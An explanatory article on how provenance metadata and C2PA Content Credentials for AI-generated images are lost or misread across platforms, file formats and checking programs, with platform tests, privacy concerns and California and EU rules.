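# Keeping provenance metadata intact and interoperable across platforms and file formats

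## What provenance metadata is and what NIST said about losing it

Provenance metadata is information attached to a photograph, video, recording or document about its origin and history: who or what made it, when, with which tools, and what happened to it afterwards. Photographers and news agencies have written it into their files for decades, mainly to keep captions and copyright notices with the pictures. Image generators can also use it to record, when they produce a picture, that the picture is synthetic. That record is more useful than a later guess, provided it reaches the viewer.

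Provenance metadata often doesn't survive when images are shared online. At the start of December 2026, pictures that appeared to show President Trump kissing a woman on a golf course were going around Threads, X and Instagram. They came from OpenAI's tools, and OpenAI embeds signed origin records in the images it generates, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council, or IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry. Viewers still had to ask whether the pictures were real. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, tried the popular detector ZeroGPT, which rated the image "93% real". An invisible watermark in the pixels settled the question. The watermark cannot show whether the signed record was still in the copies that people saw, but losing it would not have been unusual. The Coalition for Content Provenance and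 Authenticity, the group behind those records, warns that platforms that don't support them may routinely remove or corrupt them (C2PA, 2025).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had described the problem two years earlier in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), also known as AI 100-4. The report surveys technical ways of tracking where content comes from and covers metadata in section 3.1.2. Most of the terms needed to follow that section are older than generative AI.

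### Embedded fields: EXIF, XMP and IPTC

Metadata can be embedded in the same file as the picture or kept externally in a separate store. If it is external, the picture needs an identifier that leads to it. NIST considers embedded metadata simpler to use and easier to keep up to date as the content changes. However, anyone who copies or edits the file can falsify or drop the metadata. External metadata avoids this risk, but it is useful only if the user can find it.

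The most common terms for embedded metadata are EXIF, XMP and IPTC. EXIF is a block of data the camera writes, with the exposure settings, the time and often the location. XMP, which Adobe introduced in 2001, is a container for structured text inside the file and has no fields of its own. IPTC fields are a vocabulary, maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council, for details such as the creator, caption, credit line and copyright notice. Software can write some of these fields both in XMP and in the Information Interchange Model, a binary format from the early 1990s. A JPEG stores the two copies in different segments, and the software has to keep them the same.

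Digital Source Type is the most important field for AI images, and it takes one value from a fixed list. A picture straight from a digital camera gets *digitalCapture*, a picture from a text-to-image model gets *trainedAlgorithmicMedia*, and a photograph that a model has partly repainted gets *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia*. The council recommended *trainedAlgorithmicMedia* in May 2023, according to *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026), and Google promised the next day to put it on all its generated images. In late 2025 the council added fields for the AI system, its version, the prompt and the prompt's writer.

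Digital Source Type exists only in XMP. A program that discards XMP and keeps the older format will therefore preserve the photographer's name, as Rijo points out, but delete the AI label. The label is also easy to remove deliberately. One command in ExifTool, a free utility, writes it into a JPEG, and the same command with an empty value erases it. Neither change leaves a trace in the file. These fields therefore work well among people who have no reason to lie and whose software preserves them. IPTC warns site owners that their own publishing systems may be deleting the fields, sometimes to save a few bytes.

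### How a signed record works

A checksum does not protect metadata from tampering, because whoever changes the metadata can also recompute the checksum. NIST calls digital signatures the more robust solution, and the C2PA specification relies on them. C2PA's records are known publicly as Content Credentials, and the technical term for a single record is "manifest."

Suppose an image generator produces a picture of a flooded street. Its software first writes a set of statements about the file, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls assertions. One assertion lists actions, in this case that the software created the picture, and it can carry the same Digital Source Type value that IPTC uses. Another contains a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number of fixed length, and nobody can in practice find a different file with the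 same number. This assertion is called the hard binding, because it ties the manifest to the exact data of one file. Since the manifest goes inside the file that the hash describes, the software reserves a space for it, leaves that space out of the hash calculation and fills it in afterwards.

Next the software creates the claim, a list of the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with a private key. If somebody alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding. If they also change the hard binding to match, that assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they then change the claim, the signature no longer verifies.

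A signature shows only that the holder of some key made it. A certificate, like those websites use, connects the key to a name, and a certificate authority vouches for the connection. The program that checks the file looks for that authority on a trust list. Anyone can issue a certificate to themselves, so without the list the program couldn't tell a forger's signature from a newspaper's. When NIST wrote, C2PA's own list was still in progress. C2PA has since opened it to authorities that meet its published policy, under a conformance programme that also covers the products that write and read manifests. The certificate normally names a tool, such as a camera or an editing program, and IPTC points publishers who want to sign as themselves to a separate identity assertion with its own certificate. The signing software should also obtain a trusted time stamp, because without one the manifest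 stops being valid when the certificate expires.

Now suppose a picture editor crops the photo of the flooded street. The crop changes the data, so the old hash no longer matches. The editing program writes a new manifest with a new hash and its own signature, names the earlier version as an "ingredient", and copies the old manifest into the file alongside the new one. (Ingredients can also be parts of a composite, or inputs such as a prompt.) A later check compares only the newest manifest's hash with the file. To establish whether the old manifest matched the uncropped picture, it has to rely on the check the editing program ran when it opened that picture. The new manifest includes the result. The history can grow this way through any number of edits, as long as every program does the same.

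### Why an identical-looking copy fails the check

Most platforms re-encode the picture rather than crop it in an editing program that signs its edits. Re-encoding means decoding the file and compressing it again, usually to make it smaller.

Recompressing a JPEG changes the file's hash. A JPEG encoder divides the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, represents the coarse and fine variations in each block's brightness with 64 numbers, and rounds those numbers to save space. Suppose one of the numbers is 37 and the generator's encoder rounds in steps of 5. It stores 7, which a viewer's software turns back into 35. The platform then rounds that 35 in steps of 8 and stores 4, which the viewer's software turns into 32. Nobody can see a change of that size in the picture, but the hash is different because the file now contains a 4 instead of a 7.

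A hash function is designed so that even that kind of difference changes its output drastically. SHA-256, a common one, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a number that begins d7a8fbb3 in hexadecimal. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces a number that begins ef537f25. Re-encoding changes a great many bits, and according to *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), changing a single bit is enough to detach a manifest from its content.

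The checking program can report that the data differ, but not why. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) includes a table of possible outcomes in which a file with a manifest and a hash that doesn't match can be labeled "Media Modified", and the label would be the same for a harmless recompression and a swapped face. Rejecting even harmless changes makes the hard binding useful as evidence, because a tolerant hash would let a forger alter a number plate or a date while the manifest stayed valid. When a platform honestly re-encodes an upload, the specification allows it to sign a new manifest for its smaller copy and list the upload as an ingredient. If the platform doesn't do this, the remaining option is a soft binding, an identifier that the picture carries or that software computes from it, and that can lead back to a stored manifest.

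A valid C2PA manifest does not necessarily protect every field in a file. The signing software may leave ordinary metadata, including EXIF and XMP, out of the hash. Someone can then change those fields without invalidating the manifest, so the specification does not attribute them to the signer.

### What a valid signature proves

If the signature is valid, the certificate traces back to an authority on the trust list and the hash matches, then a known signer signed this record for this file, and neither the record nor the data it covers has changed since. These checks don't establish whether the record's statements are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a manifest with a claim of human authorship can be cryptographically valid even if a model generated every pixel. NIST compares the signature to a notary's act, which shows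 that the signer attested to the metadata, while any further confidence depends on trust in the signer. NIST gives the example of a signed camera image that AI inside the camera has already modified. Similarly, a signing camera pointed at an AI image on a monitor produces a valid record of a photograph.

The signer can also be someone other than the party named on the certificate. NIST mentions that a compromised certificate authority could issue valid certificates under false identities. It also mentions that cameras must store their keys on the device because they mostly work offline, so someone who steals a camera may be able to extract its key.

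A missing record proves even less, because ordinary sharing removes records from genuine and deceptive pictures alike. A picture without a record has most likely lost it on a platform or never had one. IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will one day be enough to make people wary of a picture, but that could only work if genuine pictures usually arrived with their records.

### NIST's account of the loss

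NIST writes that files often lose their metadata when people share them, for example on social media platforms. Some people remove metadata to deceive others about where a picture came from, while others do it for benign reasons such as privacy. NIST notes that metadata can reveal when, where and by whom a picture was made to unintended people, which in extreme cases could enable human rights abuses. Many platforms therefore delete at least some of it on upload. This can protect users, for example by removing their home coordinates from a holiday photo, but deleting metadata indiscriminately also removes the AI label.

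According to NIST, metadata recording can work at scale only if several conditions are all met. The industry must develop and adopt shared specifications, and the tools that create and edit content must support them. Users must opt in, if the tools respect their privacy as NIST thinks they should. Users and platforms must then leave the metadata in place, or at least save it in external repositories, which NIST says "do not yet exist on a wide scale". Even if a camera maker, a software company and a photographer all do their part, a single platform can strip the metadata for everyone who sees the picture there.

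News organisations buy a good deal of material from freelancers and eyewitnesses, who are less likely to have signing tools or certificates. NIST also doubted that the certificate system built for websites would scale to large numbers of individuals who want to sign in their own names.

Metadata can also be lost over time, because hardware, software and file formats go out of date and somebody has to migrate it to whatever replaces them. NIST proposes storing it in standardised formats that future systems will probably still support. The IPTC fields have already moved once, from the binary format of the 1990s to XMP. According to IPTC, a key feature of that transition was that each field should keep its meaning and use while only the technical details changed. A standards body and a dominant software company had to work together on the transition, and files with both versions are still in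 circulation.

The section closes with six opportunities for research and development. NIST would like to see work on attaching metadata to raw text, on which information is worth recording, on protecting the keys inside devices, on threats to users' privacy and security, and on the trade-off between complete records and concerns such as privacy and file size. The sixth item is to refine robust specifications, assess how effective they are and standardise them. No item mentions the stripping of metadata, though "robust" could be stretched to cover a record's survival on a platform. This is odd because the matching list for watermarks, a few pages earlier, asks how often people try to remove them and how often they succeed. Perhaps NIST saw watermark removal as a research problem because it takes some skill, while anyone can delete metadata. Whether a platform deletes it is also largely the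 platform's decision, and NIST had confined itself to technical approaches.

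## What happens to the metadata when a file is uploaded

A platform that receives a signed picture can read its manifest, keep the manifest in the copies it sends to viewers, and show viewers some of what it contains. It can do any of these without the others. For example, a platform can read a manifest on upload, put an AI label under the post, and then serve copies without the manifest. People who see the post know that the picture is synthetic, but if somebody saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no manifest to read. A platform could also keep the manifest in the file without showing viewers its contents, which would help only the few people who download the picture and open it in a checking program.

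The number of items a platform labels doesn't measure how many provenance records survive upload. When TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had labeled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, using a mix of Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own disclosures. TikTok could have labeled just as many items even if it had deleted every record after reading it.

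### Why platforms delete by default

Social media platforms rarely serve the file the user uploaded. They re-encode it in several sizes for feeds, phones and thumbnails, and the encoder needs only the pixels. Metadata reaches the new files only if the software copies it, and much image software doesn't do that by default.

WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, can resize pictures with either of two image libraries, GD and Imagick. GD always strips the metadata, according to a code note by the developer ironprogrammer in *C2PA metadata testing*. With Imagick, WordPress strips it unless the site's owner adds a filter to prevent this, so owners who don't know about the filter delete metadata from resized pictures unintentionally.

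Copying the metadata to the resized picture would preserve the IPTC fields but would not keep a C2PA manifest valid, because its hash would no longer match the picture. An engineer could reasonably think that a missing record is better than one that makes it look as if the user tampered with the picture.

Platforms also have the privacy reason that NIST gave for deleting metadata. Deleting all of it is the easiest way to hide a user's location, since nobody has to work out which fields reveal it. A platform would probably get into far more trouble for publishing a home address than for losing a record of where a picture came from.

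### How a platform can keep the record

C2PA is designed to let a platform re-encode a picture while keeping its provenance history intact. If the generated picture of the flooded street arrives with a valid manifest, the platform would take the following steps.

1. It checks the signature, the certificate and the hash before it changes anything.
2. It removes what it doesn't want to publish, such as GPS coordinates in the EXIF block. If the manifest itself contains a location, the platform can redact that assertion, which means deleting it and declaring the deletion in the platform's own manifest. The old signature still verifies, because it covers a list of the assertions' hashes rather than the assertions themselves.
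3. It resizes and re-encodes the picture.
4. It writes a new manifest for each copy and names the upload as an ingredient, just as an editing program does after a crop.
5. It signs each new manifest with its own certificate and obtains a time stamp.
6. It serves exactly those files.

The last step is easy to get wrong because many sites deliver their pictures through a content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies close to viewers. These networks often convert pictures to a more compact format, which changes the data again after the platform has signed it. Either the conversion has to happen before the platform signs, or the network has to sign too. In February 2025, Cloudflare, one of the largest networks, introduced a setting, off by default, that preserves Content Credentials when Cloudflare resizes a customer's images and adds a signed entry for the change.

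A platform may not want to put a manifest in every thumbnail, because the manifest could be larger than the picture. C2PA allows the platform to store manifests in an external repository instead. C2PA also allows a later program to add a manifest just to supply a trusted time stamp, for instance if the camera was offline when it signed the photo. A platform could do this for photographers as it processes their uploads.

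Platforms can keep the provenance record using existing technology, though this takes extra processing, a signing key and some care. Viewers have to trust the platform's check of the upload, just as they would trust an editing program's check.

### Tests on real platforms

In October 2025, the Washington Post tested eight social platforms with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video app (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). The reporters first confirmed that the clip had Content Credentials with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", then posted it to each platform with the default settings. No platform kept the record in the clip or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and it called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

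TikTok and LinkedIn promised in 2024 to use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had made similar promises for images but not for video, so the test did not show them breaking a promise. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, were on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

The test covered only one clip from one generator, but I would still give it some weight. Platforms process uploads automatically, so if one video loses its manifest under the default settings, other videos of the same kind very likely do too. The test is weaker evidence about photographs, which go through different software, and about labels, which may depend on how a platform's detectors treat a particular clip.

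*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and larger test with similar results. On 21 September 2026, the researchers uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files had detectable provenance signals. A day later, the researchers recorded the labels and downloaded what they could. The platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads but seemed to have stripped most of the original signals from the downloaded copies. The exceptions were signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still detect.

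| Platform | Signals it says it uses | C2PA record in downloaded copies | Where viewers see the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Meta's AI tools, industry-standard AI signals | None found (Reels only) | On the post or only in its description |
| TikTok | TikTok's AI effects, C2PA | TikTok's own record | On the post |
| X | Not specified | None found (images only) | On the post |
| YouTube | YouTube's AI tools, C2PA, an internal system | In some files | On the video or only in its description |

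Instagram labeled 14 of its 17 uploads, the most of the four platforms, yet its downloaded Reels contained no C2PA record. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the files. Someone who saves a labeled TikTok video and posts it elsewhere therefore passes on TikTok's disclosure rather than the generator's. A label also doesn't prove that a platform read a record. YouTube, for example, labeled a video from the AI tool Luma that had no mark except a visible watermark.

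The researchers downloaded the YouTube files through the creator's account, so the YouTube result may not apply to the files viewers receive. They could not download Instagram images or X videos through the ordinary interface.

Signed pictures are very rare on the wider web. IPTC's crawler, Metawatch, found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) in runs from May to 1 July 2026, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). Most of the sites where it found them are news publishers, including the Kathmandu Post, the Astana Times and Livedoor News in Japan. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own site. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its picture, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes the image.

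We can't use the crawl to measure how often websites strip manifests, because a picture that lost its manifest in WordPress looks the same as one that nobody signed. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. None of the signers was a camera maker, which could mean that publishers lose the cameras' records or that they seldom receive signed photographs.

### Cameras, phones and Apple's alternative

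More devices now create Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with them in October 2023, but that most upload paths strip them. Sony and Nikon also use them, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026). Google announced support in its Pixel 10 phones in September 2025 (Goldman, 2025) and has since added support for edits in Google Photos.

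In September 2026, Apple introduced its own alternative to C2PA, Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA-based systems attach their metadata after capture, so a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can corrupt the record without the viewer noticing. It also objects that these systems can tie a picture to a particular device or person, which is dangerous for some photographers.

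In Apple's mode, the camera sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system receives it. Two time stamps from Apple, one from before the photo and one from after, set limits on when the photographer took it. If the photographer later asks for a viewable version, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing and sign the result. Every Reference Image gets the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone.

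Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the feature the most reliable way yet to capture a photo that shows reality. Gregory works at the human rights group WITNESS and helped write C2PA's own analysis of possible harms. But the feature secures the moment of capture, and it gives the photographer an ordinary photo to edit and a separate Reference Image to check it against. A platform that re-encodes uploads would still need a way to keep the two connected.

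### The privacy objection

Some people would be less safe if platforms stopped deleting metadata. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that manifests can include precise locations and details about creators. It also cites C2PA's acknowledgement, in its own harms analysis, that use of the tools "may result in human rights violations".

In one case from WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters a name and email address, which the software by default adds to every file it exports. Months later the filmmaker films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file still contains the filmmaker's name. Masnick (2026) quotes this case at length in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched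 AI*.

Removing names would not solve the whole problem. WITNESS also describes a government that collects an activist photographer's manifests over several months and works out the photographer's movements from times, places and device identifiers, none of which is sensitive alone. A government could also require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, without any change to the C2PA specification.

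The C2PA specification calls for creators to opt in and lets software redact sensitive assertions, but both safeguards have limits. The filmmaker's case shows that an opt-in offers little protection when software sets the choice by default. The World Privacy Forum notes that some kinds of assertion can't be redacted, and that C2PA warns that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. For example, an earlier copy of the file may still be in circulation.

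An AI disclosure doesn't need to identify anyone. A platform can keep the statement that a certain model generated a picture and delete the user's name and location. The specification fits this approach fairly well, since it does not allow software to redact the list of actions, where a generator normally discloses its use of AI. An earlier California bill took the same approach. According to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required platforms to keep data about the system that made the content and delete data about the user, or delete both if they could not separate them. This seems right for AI images but works less well for photographs of real events, where viewers often want to check the time and place.

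WITNESS wants safeguards rather than an end to provenance records, and Gregory praises Apple for not making trust in a picture depend on the photographer's identity.

### What California will require

From 1 January 2027, California will be able to fine large platforms for stripping provenance records. The legislature created the duty not to strip them in a 2025 law, AB 853, and rewrote it before it took effect. The governor signed the new version, AB 2713, on 30 September 2026, along with SB 1000, which changed the definitions.

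The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) requires a large online platform to detect provenance data in the content it distributes. The platform's interface must reliably indicate whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a device such as a camera. Users must be able to see the name of the AI system or device, if there is one, and whether the content has a digital signature. They must also be able to inspect the system's provenance data. The platform can display it, link to a site that does, or let users download it.

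Users could originally download the content together with its data. Copyright owners privately raised concerns about piracy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), and users can now download only the data, in a format that is hard to attach to unrelated content.

The law also forbids platforms from knowingly stripping system provenance data or digital signatures from content that people upload, view or download there, "to the extent technically feasible". Labeling a post is therefore not enough if the platform deletes the file's provenance data. Platforms may argue about what is feasible at their scale, but the pipeline described above will make it hard to argue that re-encoding forces them to remove the data.

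SB 1000 (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) applies the duties to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than 2 million unique monthly users. A messaging service counts if it lets people send content to more than 100 users at once. Ordinary news sites appear to fall outside the definition, so the losses in WordPress could continue. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Starting in 2028, camera and phone makers must ensure that new devices embed provenance data by default and give users a choice about it.

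Platforms do not have to maintain or display personal information, and they can ignore data that doesn't comply or interoperate with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA manifests should meet that requirement, and IPTC's Digital Source Type probably does too, even though it is unsigned. But the ban on stripping metadata covers only signatures and data that can't reasonably be associated with a particular user. A platform could therefore keep the AI label in a photograph's IPTC fields, delete the photographer's name, and still comply.

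## Why one system cannot read another's record

A provenance record that survives an upload may still be unusable by the next program. To use it, the program must check the part of the file that holds the record, support the record's vocabulary and specification version, and trust the signer. If any of these conditions fails, viewers may see no label, just as if the platform had deleted the record.

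The simplest failure is looking in the wrong place. Meta AI writes its AI label in XMP, so a platform that checks only for a C2PA manifest misses it.

Since September 2025, AI services in China have had to write a field called AIGC into their files' metadata, with a code that marks the content as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. A program that recognizes only IPTC's term *trainedAlgorithmicMedia* could find this field but fail to interpret the code, because the two systems use different vocabularies.

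Incompatible versions have caused trouble since C2PA's early days. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group, maintains a free program for checking manifests. The group's *c2patool 0.26.48* includes an old release note recommending that users move to version 0.6.0, which could validate a new manifest format but not yet create it. Older versions of the program could not check files in the new format.

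The fourth condition, trust, can fail even when the program reads everything correctly. Under C2PA, every checking program must recognise the C2PA trust list and may add other authorities. If a group of newspapers adds its own authority, their signed photos will pass in each other's newsrooms, but other software will report an unknown signer.

An unsigned IPTC field is easier to read than a manifest because the reading system does not have to trust a signer, though the other conditions still apply.

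### Indicator's two audits

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, has the best evidence on how often these failures happen. For its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best with images, labeling 55% correctly. TikTok labeled AI videos only if they came from its own in-app tool.

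Some of these failures were not interoperability problems. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators, which they presumably know how to recognise. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A missing label therefore doesn't prove that the platform couldn't read the record.

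In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was adding C2PA records more consistently.

IPTC (2026) inferred from these results what each platform seems to read. If someone made the picture of the flooded street once with each of the three companies' generators and posted all three versions, the following would happen, according to IPTC's account.

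| Generator | Where it writes the AI label | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | XMP | Sometimes labeled | Not labeled | Labeled |
| OpenAI | C2PA manifest | Not labeled | Labeled | Labeled |
| Google Gemini | C2PA manifest, different version | Not labeled | Labeled | Not labeled |

All three generators label synthetic pictures using the same vocabulary, IPTC's Digital Source Type, but Instagram seems to look for the label only in XMP, and LinkedIn only in C2PA manifests. Pinterest looks in both places but apparently can't interpret the more complex statements in Google's manifests.

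This is an inference from which posts got labels, since the platforms have not published how their software reads files. But it fits the numbers for LinkedIn and Pinterest. If Indicator used about the same number of files from each company, a platform that recognised two of the three generators would label 67% of the files. LinkedIn and Pinterest would then have the same score even though one missed Meta's files and the other missed Google's.

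The explanation works less well for Instagram. If the 105 images were split equally, about 35 came from Meta AI, and a platform that reliably read XMP would have labeled all of them rather than 15. Indicator also found that labeling varied with the device used for the upload, which the label's position in the original file can't explain by itself. Some phones or apps may remove metadata before the platform receives the file. Instagram may also have changed since March, because it labeled most of the uploads in the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

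### Writing both records

IPTC recommends that every generator write the AI label twice, once in XMP and once in a C2PA manifest. This is good advice, because the extra field takes up very little space and, according to IPTC, would close every gap in the table. Instagram would find the XMP copy in OpenAI's and Google's pictures, and LinkedIn would find a manifest in Meta's. Pinterest could label Google's pictures from the XMP field without interpreting the manifest.

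The drawback is that the manifest and the XMP metadata can disagree. Someone could write *trainedAlgorithmicMedia* into the XMP of a genuine photograph that has a valid manifest. If the signing software had left XMP out of the hash, the manifest would remain valid. Instagram might then label the photo as AI while LinkedIn showed that a camera took it. A mismatch can also happen by accident, for example when an editing program updates the XMP field but copies the old manifest unchanged.

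A platform could sensibly use the signed statement whenever the manifest is valid and covers the file, and treat the XMP field as a hint when there is no manifest. If the two conflict, the platform should probably report the conflict rather than silently choose one. Publishers can also put a signed copy of their descriptive metadata inside the manifest, using an assertion the Creator Assertions Working Group designed for this purpose. A program can then compare the two copies to find which fields have changed.

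*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) shows how unprotected metadata can mislead. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's GPS location out of the hash, which C2PA allows so that people can remove such data later. When the researchers changed the location in a signed photo, a checking tool that had passed C2PA's conformance programme displayed the false location without detecting the change.

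The location lay outside the hash, so strictly speaking the signature did not fail. But a viewer who sees a location in a checking program will naturally assume that the program has checked it. Golaszewski and colleagues want the hash to cover the whole file, with additional signatures for later deletions. That would be safer, but a picture desk would then have to sign the file again after correcting a caption.

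### When checking programs disagree

The same analysis found a more basic problem. Two conforming programs can give opposite results for the same file. The photographer Adam Horshack had shown how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking program still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming program, reported it as invalid. Neither program showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

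C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons. The only method it permits is to ask a server about a particular certificate, which can reveal that somebody is checking a file signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that a program could instead download a list of all revoked certificates and search it locally. C2PA forbids this method, although they argue that it protects privacy better.

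An attacker can also replace the time stamp, because it protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to it. Checking programs then display the new date without a warning. Files can stop validating even without an attack. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, partly because of an expired certificate.

The researchers conclude that C2PA is not ready for journalism or legal evidence. That seems right when a case depends on the date or location of a photo, or when someone has a strong motive to attack the system. The conclusion matters less for an AI label on an ordinary social media post, where the usual problem is that the platform never reads the record. Krawetz is not neutral, having created SEAL, a competing system. However, the team included researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore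 County and the US National Security Agency, and the examples are specific enough for others to check.

C2PA does not appear to have published a rebuttal. It adopted some of the suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

### Versions, ISO and the conformance programme

C2PA (2026) dates version 2.3 to 5 January 2026. Version 2.4 followed in April and appears to be current. Frequent revisions let C2PA fix mistakes and add file formats, but after each revision, generators and platforms can end up supporting different versions.

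An international standard would give companies a more stable specification to follow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a draft standard for Content Credentials, ISO/DIS 22144. It was on a fast track, so a positive vote would lead straight to publication. ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, voted no in *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* and reminded the drafters to check the versions of the other standards that the draft cites. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) expected approval by 2025 or 2026. As of April 2026, though, Golaszewski and colleagues still wrote that C2PA was "not a government or international standard".

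C2PA soft-launched its conformance programme in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi programmes and says it ensures that products are secure and interoperable. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification rests largely on what companies report about their own products. Nobody examines the source code or tests how the products work, and the programme sets no security requirements for software that checks provenance metadata.

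Self-reporting is unlikely to catch the kind of failure that IPTC described at Pinterest. Google could truthfully report that its manifests follow the specification, and Pinterest that it reads manifests. Somebody has to test Google's files in Pinterest's software to find the problem.

### Files, pasted text and broadcasts

Even a program that fully supports C2PA has to look for the manifest in a different place in each file format. In a JPEG, the manifest is in segments ahead of the picture data. It has its own chunk in a PNG and its own box in an MP4 video. In an MP3, it goes into the same kind of tag as the song title, and in a PDF it is an embedded attachment. Software that converts a PNG to a JPEG therefore has to move the old manifest to a different place as well as write a new one. If a format has no place for a manifest, C2PA allows a separate file, which the receiving program has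 to find.

Version 2.3 of the specification added live video, plain text documents, Ogg Vorbis audio and large AVI files, according to C2PA (2026). However, products don't necessarily support every format in the specification. As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* for individual creators covers only still photographs, although since 2025 Sony has sold a professional camcorder that signs video.

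Text is the hardest case. A Word document or PDF can hold a manifest, but copying two paragraphs into an email doesn't copy the manifest. C2PA's method for plain text encodes the manifest as invisible Unicode characters among the visible ones. These can survive copying, but many websites and apps remove unusual characters. An excerpt also no longer matches the hash of the full text, so a chatbot's answer will usually lose its record the first time somebody quotes part of it.

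Broadcasters need every stage between the camera lens and the viewer's screen to preserve the record. Adobe Premiere supports C2PA, but specialised news-editing tools do not, according to *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026). The station's archive system, video servers and encoders must support it too. Japan's broadcast signals can't yet carry C2PA data, so the record ends at the transmitter even if every earlier stage has preserved it. Some newsrooms still use C2PA internally. One Japanese broadcaster had used it in production for a year by October 2026, according to IPTC.

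### Rivals and neighbours of C2PA

SEAL is C2PA's most direct competitor because it also signs files. They differ mainly in whom the checking program has to trust. A SEAL signer publishes a public key in the internet's domain name records, so the signature shows that whoever controls a domain signed the file. This is cheap for a small publisher because it requires no certificate authority or trust list. However, a domain name doesn't show whether a camera or a generator made the picture. A file could carry both signatures, but adding the second can change data that the first one covers, so the software must be designed to handle both.

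JPEG Trust is more of a companion to C2PA. It lets an organisation list the file properties it cares about and produces a report on whether a file has them. A newspaper might require a known camera and no AI edits, while an advertising agency might only want to know who owns the rights. The ISO draft also uses manifests, hashes and signatures, and has an annex on its relationship to Content Credentials.

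China's label can coexist with C2PA in the same file, and a company that sells its generator worldwide may have to write both. The Chinese field records the service that made the content and an identification number for it. Platforms in China must look for the field and show users a label if they find it. The field doesn't need a signature, so it resembles IPTC's label more than a C2PA manifest. The advantage of China's label is that the law requires both generators and platforms to use the same field, which no voluntary standard has achieved.

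### What European law requires

The European Union regulates AI generators more than platforms. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, using technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave existing products more time. *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, states that systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while those placed on the market from 2 August had to comply immediately. Content already circulating before 2 August doesn't need a mark, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), although the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

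The law does not define "interoperable" in technical terms. A voluntary code from June 2026, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), provides more detail. Its signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). In most cases, the code calls for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text needs only the watermark, because the code treats it as unable to carry metadata, and very short text needs neither.

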